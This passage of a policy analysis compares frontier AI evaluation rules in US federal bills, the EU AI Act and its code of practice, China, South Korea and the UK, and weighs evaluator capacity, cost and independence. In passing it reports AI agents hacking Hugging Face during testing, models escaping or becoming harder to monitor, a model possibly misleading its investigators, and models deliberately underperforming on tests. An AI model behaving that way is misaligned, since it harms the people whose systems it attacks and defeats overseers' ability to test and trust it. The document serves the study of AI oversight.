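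ARI objects that the bill leaves this weighing to developers, who have strong reasons to release risky models. The objection is correct about the initial decision to release, because the bill doesn't make developers wait for a verifier's approval. A verifier can disagree afterward, and must refer a model to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk.

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. This would be the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

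### When the checks would begin

The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules, but sets no deadline for granting the first license. Very large developers must hire a verifier within a year of that first license. If Trump signed the bill on March 1, 2027, the rules would be due on August 28. If the first verifier then got its license on December 1, these developers would have until December 1, 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until June 2029, 27 months after the bill became law.

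Some delay is unavoidable because the United States doesn't yet have licensed verifiers. An Under Secretary who opposed the system could prolong the delay indefinitely by licensing nobody. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report each year on how many verifiers exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. Those reports would show that the system had stalled, but they couldn't force the Under Secretary to issue licenses. A better rule would require CAISI to assess the developers itself if no verifier had a license by a fixed date.

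Trahan proposed revisions to the bill in November 2026. They don't change the text introduced in July unless a committee adopts them or the sponsors introduce a new bill.

### One national standard or stronger state laws?

Congress debated preempting state AI laws before it had a serious testing bill. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called the proposed ban "too blunt".

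In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a shorter ban in a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The laws affected included California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thought its preemption was so broad that the bill would do more harm than good overall. Some on the right also objected, including Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, who called preemption a "non-starter" in a quote in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

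The FRONTIER Act would preempt fewer kinds of law, but with no time limit. States could not adopt or enforce "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and evaluations, or incident reports. The Act would not preempt laws on child safety, government purchasing or businesses that merely use AI, nor general laws that don't single out AI developers. So California probably could still have sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's Unfair Competition Law.

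Some critics came to support the bill because its wording was narrowed. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said in a statement collected by Capitol Releases that the earlier draft had caused concern but that the July bill was the strongest AI safety proposal to date.

The meaning of "new" in that clause is unclear. If it refers to duties that a state creates after the act passes, California could keep enforcing SB 53, and Massachusetts would have a reason to pass its own law before then. But the clause also forbids states to "enforce" such laws, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of laws the clause targets. A court would probably give that summary some weight but would not be bound by it. Congress could avoid years of litigation by naming the statutes it wants to displace.

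The sponsors mainly argue that developers need one set of rules. Representative Scott Peters warned of a "fifty-state patchwork". His concern, like OpenAI's complaint about fragmentation in Massachusetts, is mostly about future state laws. The federal government is also better placed to test for some dangers, because state attorneys general lack nuclear laboratories and classified cyber benchmarks, and have little authority over what happens when a pathogen crosses a border.

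For the biggest companies, the FRONTIER Act would be stronger than any state law now in force. It would add assessments every six months and a power to stop a dangerous model. Each day of a continuing violation could bring a penalty of up to $1 million, so a developer that skipped its audit for 90 days could owe $90 million. The maximum for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue for the federal penalties.

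The federal law would require less of smaller developers. Tarn earned $700 million last year. Even if it had earned that much in each of the last three years, its $2.1 billion total would be well below the $5 billion at which a developer must hire a verifier. If Tarn had spent at least $1 billion on AI over those years, it would need a yearly compliance audit. If it had spent less, it would only have to publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents. Massachusetts would require three or four outside evaluations of Tarn's models each year, and the federal law would block that requirement without replacing it.

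The federal duties wouldn't apply to Wren, because they cover only developers above 10^26 FLOP. The ban on state rules would still protect it, because that covers anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model of any size. If a state learned that Wren's cheap model could hack into hospitals' computers, it could not order an outside evaluation. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't require one either, and its emergency orders cover only frontier models.

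The preemption clause also has no start date, so it would apply as soon as the act became law. Developers, however, would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire auditors, and considerably longer to hire verifiers. If the clause displaced existing laws, a developer that California now requires to follow its own framework might have no enforceable framework for a year.

Advocates of stronger state laws want the federal standard to be a minimum. In a September 16 letter, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asked Senate leaders for government-set standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. Jacobs has likewise called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling".

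Recent history supports them. Nearly everything in the FRONTIER Act's rules for large developers appeared first in California or Illinois. Even OpenAI's proposal for a single federal law depends on the states' work. Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the California, New York and Illinois laws and then preempt the states. If the Senate had kept the ten-year ban in 2025, Congress would have had much less to copy. Trump also ended Biden's reporting rule quickly, which is another reason not to give one federal official all the enforcement power.

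The case for a single standard is strongest where a federal evaluation is taking place. Congress could therefore wait to preempt a state's evaluation requirement for a developer until a licensed verifier delivers its first full report on that developer. The largest companies would then avoid duplicate evaluations. States could still require tests of Tarn and Wren, and state requirements would stay in force if the Commerce Department was slow to license verifiers.

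### The position in January 2027

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't become law by then will lapse. In September, the FRONTIER Act was still awaiting action in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to a record of the House bill, which had also been referred to the Science Committee. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill had not advanced since it was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025. With so little time left, the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress.

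Congress then changes hands, and new committee chairs will decide which bills get a hearing. The FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI outline and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill all have sponsors in both parties, so each will still have a sponsor in the majority. To become law, any bill will also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Trump has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. That may be why Representative Suhas Subramanyam, another sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called it "not perfect" but stressed the need for a bill that could become law.

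Massachusetts has until January 5, two days after the federal bills lapse, to decide whether to adopt its own evaluations. If it does, developers would probably have to engage their first evaluators by August 2027, almost certainly before any federal verifier had a license. The sponsors of a new FRONTIER Act would then have to decide whether to cancel evaluations already under way.

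## What do the European Union and other countries require?

Massachusetts and Congress are still debating their proposals, but the European Union already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't. A voluntary code provides the details and calls for a full reassessment every six months, with three exceptions. China requires tests before a chatbot's public release, but mostly for forbidden content. South Korea requires developers to assess risks but has delayed fines. The United Kingdom has one of the most experienced government testers, but no law requires developers to work with it.

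### The duty to evaluate

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers of models with systemic risk to "perform model evaluation in accordance with standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art. They must also carry out and document adversarial testing, or red-teaming. Tarn's model is above the Act's computation threshold, so Tarn would have these duties if it offered the model in the EU.

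The EU requires Tarn to test its models, whereas California only requires it to describe an approach to testing and follow it. A framework that didn't commit Tarn to any testing would therefore not satisfy Article 55. But the clause doesn't name any capabilities, set a minimum score or specify how often to test.

The European Commission's *Recital 114*, an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret the Act, calls for continuous risk assessment and for model evaluation, particularly before the developer first offers the model in the EU. It allows either the developer's own staff or outsiders to do the testing. A developer that relied on the Act alone could therefore argue that it needed only one thorough evaluation before release and some monitoring afterward.

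### Light tests and full assessments

The code of practice is much more specific. The Commission published the final version in July 2025, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The part on systemic risk, available in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, provides for two levels of testing.

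Signatories run light tests, such as automated ones, "at appropriate trigger points" throughout a model's life, starting in development. Each developer chooses its triggers and justifies them in its framework. It can base them on elapsed time, training computation, the stage of development, who has access, the computing power available for each answer, or the model's tools. Tarn might run an automated hacking test whenever a model's training computation doubles, then once a month after release. These tests don't have to meet the code's quality standards, but Tarn would have to look more closely if a result was worrying.

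Signatories commit that they "will" run light tests, whereas OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says only that the company "may from time to time" run them. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model developers, receives every signatory's framework unredacted and could ask OpenAI to explain the difference.

A full assessment takes much more work. The developer identifies the systemic risks, tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the model again. Signatories must do a full assessment before releasing a model and whenever they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for the model's safety "has been materially undermined". They must also repeat it every six months for their most capable models on the market.

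The examples of such grounds include most of the ways a finished model can become more dangerous, such as further training, new tools, and more computing power per answer. They also include a serious incident involving the model or a similar one, and outside developments that make earlier test results less valid. If someone else published a much better hacking tool that Tarn's model could use, Tarn would need to reassess the model once it noticed the tool. Signatories must monitor their models after release, for example by running bug bounties or watching public forums and known malware, so Tarn could not easily excuse missing the tool by saying it hadn't looked.

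When the developer itself makes a material change, it must finish the full assessment before customers get the new version. The code lists access to additional tools as an example of a material change, so Tarn would almost certainly have had to reassess its model before connecting it to a web browser in March.

| Step | Deadline in the code |
|---|---|
| Approve the framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release |
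| Send the framework to the AI Office | Within five business days of approving it |
| Send the model report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith and has an interim report |
| Reassess after a deliberate material change | Before the change reaches the market |
| Update the reports on the most capable models | "At least every six months", with three exceptions |
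| Send an updated report | Within five business days of approving it |
| Review the framework | Every 12 months, or sooner if it may no longer be adequate |

### The six-month rule and its exceptions

The six-month update has to rest on the results of a full assessment, so a developer can't satisfy it by changing the date on an old report. But the developer may reuse any parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". It doesn't have to send an update at all in three cases:

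1. the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances have not changed" since the last report;
2. the developer "will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month";
3. the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk the developer has identified.

If Tarn changed nothing between January and July, it could use the first exception and skip the update. This saves some pointless work, but an unchanged model can still be more capable than its last test showed. Tarn would need to run at least a few new tests before it could honestly say that the model's capabilities hadn't changed. OpenAI's framework makes this exception easier to use, because it requires no update unless capabilities have *materially* changed.

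The second exception is as open to abuse as OpenAI's version, because the code doesn't limit how often a developer may use it when a release is delayed.

The third exception applies only if the developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and knows of no difference in capabilities, behavior or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on lightweight benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities. A saturated benchmark would be a poor basis for this comparison.

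The reference model will usually have gone through a full assessment. A model that was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025 can also qualify without one, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. If a reference model stops qualifying, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped.

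The six-month rule is most useful when a model changes gradually. Even if Tarn argued that none of its five 30 percent updates was material on its own, it could not claim after six months that the model hadn't changed, and the higher scores would rule out the third exception. Tarn would then have to do a full assessment unless a successor was less than a month away.

### What counts as a good test

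Tarn's virology exam would not meet the code's standards, because it counted refusals as wrong answers. Under the code, testers must have suitable access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also have enough engineering support to find and fix refusals and software bugs that make a model look less capable than it is.

Elicitation must be at least state of the art. Testers have to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and give it the tools it's likely to have in real use. If Tarn's threat model is a criminal gang that can fine-tune models, Tarn has to fine-tune the model too. Testers must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms.

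The code gives "at least 20 business days" as an appropriate time for testing most risks with most methods. That is four weeks, half the length of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, and longer than the 21 calendar days in Senator Warner's bill. The 20 days include designing, debugging, running and analyzing a test, so evaluators who invent a new method may need more time.

The model report must include all the results needed to understand the model's risks, how the testers elicited and scored the model's capabilities, and comparisons with human performance where these apply. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. An official reading those samples might notice within minutes that Tarn's model was refusing to answer.

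This is much closer to a quality standard than anything in the three US state laws, but "adequate", "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art" still need interpreting. The drafters chose such words to avoid locking in a bad test, but the AI Office will need staff who can tell when the methods a developer calls state-of-the-art are a year old.

### Outside evaluators

Signatories must have both their own staff and independent external evaluators test a model, with adequate access, information and time. The code defines independence in almost the same words as the Massachusetts bill.

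There are two exceptions. A developer doesn't need an outside evaluator if its model is about as safe as a reference model, or safer. It also doesn't need one if it "fail[s] to appoint adequately qualified" evaluators despite starting its search early. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. In that case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain to the AI Office why no outside evaluator took part.

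The second exception makes sense because few organizations can do this work. But a developer could abuse it by advertising for four weeks, offering unattractive terms and then reporting that nobody suitable had applied. The AI Office could prevent this by keeping its own list of willing evaluators and asking developers why they rejected anyone on it.

The code also provides for outside testing after release. Unless the model is similarly safe or safer, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The developer must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. An evaluator who thought of a better test in May could run it without waiting for Tarn's next report. The US state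 laws contain nothing comparable. The code doesn't require anyone to use this access, though, so outsiders might never test a model that doesn't interest them.

### Developers that haven't signed

The code is voluntary, but Article 55 is mandatory. Meta has refused to sign the code, and Soares reports that X signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers testing.

A developer that hasn't signed the code must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means". Kodama and Chen quote the Commission's guidelines, which suggest a gap analysis comparing the developer's measures with those in the code. The guidelines also say that such developers may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

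If Tarn stayed out of the code and tested its models once a year, it would have to explain why that protects the public as well as the code's combination of triggers and six-month updates does. The Commission might reject the explanation, but it would need to show that Tarn had breached Article 55. That article doesn't mention six months, so the interval is a benchmark for Tarn rather than a rule.

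Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### What the Commission can do

The Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, and order a developer to reduce risks, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Tarn, 3 percent would be $21 million, which is 21 times California's maximum for a single violation.

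The Commission can also remove a model from the market. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said at a press briefing on September 11 that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

A separate law, the Digital Omnibus, amended the AI Act in July 2026. Its proposed delay to the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, doesn't directly affect the powers over model developers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the amendment also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. The AI Office can therefore examine both Tarn's model and the coding agent Tarn builds on it.

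So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that a company that doesn't answer can receive a second request and then a fine.

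The Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins by models that were being tested. It had found the documents that the companies provided voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Euronews. In November it asked for more, including how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. The Commission also asked about claims that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

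Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly within the month. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Does the Act apply before release?

Those investigations could settle whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

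According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission might argue that the incidents show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Legal experts doubted in October that the Act covers internal research. The argument would be easier to make if the model being tested were already on the market, because the developer's duties to evaluate it would clearly have begun.

The code covers more than the definition does. Signatories commit to light tests during development, and to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. But if the courts read the exclusion broadly, the Commission might be unable to fine anyone for neglecting those commitments before release. The six-month update also doesn't cover unreleased models, so Tarn could use a stronger model internally for eight months without reporting on it to the AI Office.

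### Can the AI Office check the results?

The AI Office receives model reports unredacted unless national security law requires redactions, while the public gets at most a summary. Oversight therefore depends largely on whether the office's staff can evaluate what developers send them. Soares reports that the office has 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone.

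If 15 developers each sent two reports a year, the office would receive one about every 12 days. Its safety team would also have to deal with incidents, and signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser who will support the office's model testing.

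Several advocacy groups, with researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders in November that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Uuk reports that they want the EU to build the capacity to verify computation figures and test results. They are right that relying on these declarations is the main practical weakness. The Commission can already obtain access to a model and test it, so it needs people and computers more than new powers. Even three surprise evaluations a year would give developers a stronger reason to report their own results carefully.

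### Is this regular testing?

The EU's rules come close to requiring regular testing for a signatory that keeps improving its best model. The signatory must run light tests between releases, complete a full assessment before each material change, and normally involve outside evaluators. The rules are weaker for a developer that doesn't change its model or hasn't signed, because they set no fixed date by which either must run a new test.

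The Massachusetts bill is stricter about timing, because its 120-day limit applies whether or not a model has changed. But it doesn't expressly require tests, whereas the EU's code requires them and describes in some detail how to run them well. A legislature could usefully combine the Massachusetts schedule with the EU's standards for elicitation, access and time.

The Commission could fix much of this by revising the code, without a new law. The drafting chairs recommended reviewing the code regularly, such as every two years, which would make the first review due in July 2027. A revised code could require new light tests every six months, even if the model has not changed, and limit how long a developer may reuse an old result. It could also allow the exception for an upcoming release only once per model.

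### China: tests before release, mostly for content

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilize people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers ordinary chatbots, and providers complete the process before launch. The measures don't cover models a company uses only internally.

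A technical document from February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, explains what the assessment involves. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The provider, or a firm it hires, writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, chosen at random. At least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The provider also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of them. Officials may then question the model themselves.

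The 2024 document calls for providers to refresh the main set of questions at least once a month and to repeat the assessment after important updates to the model. The monthly interval is shorter than any in the US or EU rules, but it applies only to refreshing the questions, so a provider could do that every month without repeating the full test until the model's next important update.

Most of the 31 risks concern what a chatbot's answers contain, such as calls to overthrow the state, ethnic discrimination, commercial secrets or private information. The list doesn't include a test of whether a model can take over a hospital network or help a beginner make a pathogen. The pass mark is also unsuitable for dangerous capabilities, because a model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That failure rate might be tolerable for rude jokes, but not for instructions for making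 nerve agents.

The refusal test measures safeguards rather than capabilities, which is a serious limitation in a country whose leading developers often publish their weights.

Chinese authorities are aware of the more extreme risks. The 2024 document urged providers to watch for models that could deceive people or copy themselves, and for people using models to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. A voluntary national framework from September 2025 also covers weapons and loss of control. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on January 1, 2026 commit the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks. These texts could lead to mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities, but none of them specifies a test, a threshold or how often to test.

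### South Korea: a broad duty with a small fine

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It requires developers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life if the system was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP and meets further conditions. These developers must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report their results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

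The phrase "throughout the system's life" implies more than one assessment. But the Act doesn't specify dangerous-capability evaluations, outside testers or a fixed interval, so Tarn could try to comply with a written risk assessment and its virology exam. The ministry could fill this gap with detailed guidance.

The penalty is the weakest part of the law. A developer that neglects its safety duties risks a fine only if it then disobeys an order to correct the problem. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which Tarn earns in 15 minutes. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so none should be due before January 22, 2027. For a large foreign developer, the order would matter more than the fine, because defying a government could damage its business in the country.

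### The United Kingdom: testing by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It often gets access before a model's release and can privately tell the developer about weaknesses in time to fix them before the public gets the model. The institute studies biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, as well as loss of control, so it covers the most dangerous capabilities far better than China's mandatory tests do.

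The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter described UK AISI as a model for recruiting. They credited its success to head-hunting, fast hiring and technical salaries that were unusually high for government, and said that it "does not even have regulation to enforce".

This lack of legal power has probably made cooperation easier. A developer can show UK AISI an unfinished model without fearing that a bad result will lead to a fine. But the developer decides which version to share and for how long, and it can stop sharing. If Tarn gave UK AISI three days with a model that refuses risky questions, the institute could object but couldn't order Tarn to provide a better version.

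The UK's Labour government announced in July 2024 that it would seek to regulate developers of the most powerful models. It then delayed the bill and had not published a text by the start of 2026. Lord Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, introduced his own bill in March 2025 to create an AI authority and make companies accept independent audits, but bills like his rarely become law without government support. A short bill could keep UK AISI's cooperative approach and add a power to demand access when a developer refuses it.

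### The four jurisdictions compared

| Jurisdiction | Legal force | Capabilities | Interval | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 | Binding; fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Those that create systemic risk | None stated | Developer or outsider |
| EU, code of practice | Voluntary, but a recognized way to comply with Article 55 | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation and other systemic risks | Before release, after material changes, and every six months with three exceptions | Developer and independent evaluators, with two exceptions |
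| China | Binding for public services | Mainly forbidden content | Before release and after important updates; monthly refresh of questions | Provider or a firm it hires, then officials |
| South Korea | Binding; fines up to 30 million won, after a grace period | Not specified | "Throughout the system's life", with no fixed dates | Developer |
| United Kingdom | None | Biological, chemical, cyber and loss of control | By agreement, often before release | UK AISI |

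## Who should run the tests, and what keeps them honest?

A law could assign testing to developers, private evaluators, a government body or some combination. These testers differ in how well they know the model, how much access they have to it, and how much they lose by reporting dangerous capabilities.

### What each tester brings

Tarn's own engineers know the model best and can test any checkpoint at any time, with as much computing power as Tarn will give them. But a bad result may delay the product their salaries depend on.

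A private evaluator can compare models from several companies and has no product to sell. The best-known one, METR, lists 25 technical staff besides its leadership. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though they give it large amounts of free computing. The main difficulty for private evaluators is getting access to models. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers now get days with an unreleased model instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit.

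Private evaluators also have to guard other companies' secrets. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality and codenames for unreleased models. Even so, ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that an intruder got into a METR system through a badly secured app and spent METR's computing credits for three weeks. METR didn't notice because its normal usage is so high. A law that gives evaluators more access should also pay for better security.

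A government body can use classified intelligence about real attackers and doesn't need the developer's money. UK AISI has roughly 100 technical experts among about 200 staff, according to Rosa Del Mar's *Uk Aisi Institutional Capacity And Operating Model* (2026), a newsletter's summary of an interview. In the United States, however, CAISI still lacks the clearances and channels it would need to use information from intelligence agencies in its tests, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A government tester is also exposed to political pressure, because ministers who want a national company to win the AI race may not welcome a report that its model is dangerous.

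| | Developer | Private evaluator | Government body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | Best | Depends on what the developer shares | Same, plus intelligence on attackers |
| Access | Complete | Usually by permission | By agreement in the US and UK; the EU can demand it |
| Independence | Lowest | Depends on who chooses it, pays it and lets it in | Free of the developer's money, but exposed to politics |
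| Security clearance | Needs a government sponsor | Needs a government sponsor | Can clear its own staff, though slowly |
| Capacity | Largest | 25 listed technical staff at METR | About 100 technical experts at UK AISI |

### Are there enough evaluators?

Between March 12 and June 26, 2026, METR published four reviews or evaluations. Most were narrow; for example, one covered a single section of an Anthropic report, and another covered part of Anthropic's internal monitoring.

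The best public figure for cost comes from the investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research did the work in six days, according to Platformer, though they had planned to spend two. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that they used about $400,000 in credits to have an OpenAI model read more than 70,000 messages. This was an inquiry into one incident, not a capability test, so the figure is only a rough guide to what testing would cost.

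We can use these figures to estimate what regular testing would need. Suppose, as in the earlier Massachusetts example, that each developer has four evaluations a year covering three categories of risk. Six specialists spend four weeks on each category and use $400,000 of computing. They spend the same amount of time building new tests, because models keep becoming too capable for the old ones. A specialist works 44 weeks a year and costs $500,000, including overheads.

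| | 5 developers | 15 developers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments a year | 60 | 180 |
| Specialists needed | 65 | 196 |
| Staff cost | $33 million | $98 million |
| Computing cost | $24 million | $72 million |
| Total | $57 million | $170 million |

On these assumptions, METR and UK AISI together have enough technical staff for five developers but not for fifteen. In practice they would struggle even with five, because UK AISI also advises ministers and funds research, and METR mostly studies whether developers could lose control of their models, which is little help with tests that require expertise in virology. Evaluators could probably serve the five largest developers several times a year if they hired more biologists and did little else, but serving fifteen would require new organizations.

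*US needs nimble approach to technological governance* (Albergotti, 2026) mentions the objection that AI oversight may be too expensive. The estimated cost is about $11 million a year per developer, or 1.6 percent of Tarn's revenue. That would be a noticeable expense for Tarn but not for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

Some costs are harder to predict. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cyber test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. Buying 20 for a test would cost $1 million to $2 million, before the cost of running it. A government tester might get some flaws free from its country's intelligence agencies.

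### When the tested company is the customer

Suppose Tarn pays an evaluator $2 million a year and can hire someone else the next year if the report is harsh. The evaluator can protect its contract without lying, by choosing an easier test, accepting a shorter visit or writing "some concern" where it meant "serious concern". Other evaluators will see who gets hired, so a reputation for leniency will help them win contracts.

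Refusing the developer's money doesn't fully solve this problem, because the developer still controls access to the model. Companies grant that access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side", as former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios.

The Hugging Face investigation shows how much a company can control without paying investigators a fee. OpenAI asked for the work and limited it to events between July 7 and July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It also supplied the credits. The model that read the messages came from the same family as one that took part in the attack, and TNW reports that the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. Their 91-page report still embarrassed OpenAI, which suggests that they were honest, but they could not investigate anything that happened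 after July 13.

Evaluators sometimes disagree with developers in public. In May 2026, METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR found that a staff survey in the report was too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about risk. This public criticism is encouraging, but a developer that expects a critical review can decline the next one.

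### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a way to reduce this conflict of interest. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator.

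The system had good safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The average fee was 24,000 rupees (about $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

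The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
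- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end, the researchers rechecked a sample of those factories too, without warning the auditors.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles. In the rechecks, 59 percent did. Auditors reported that 73 percent of factories were just under the limit, where a false reading would attract little attention, but only 19 percent actually were. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed that a factory complied.

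The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. But some false reporting remained. Auditors under the new rules still reported 39 percent of factories as just under the particle limit, compared with 14 percent in the rechecks.

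About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules than at the others. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Duflo and colleagues think the dirtiest factories cut the most because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one factory in ten.

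The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. A factory that still chooses its auditor can look for a lenient one even if a central pool pays the fee, and it can bribe an auditor assigned by officials if nobody rechecks the work.

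### What carries over to AI

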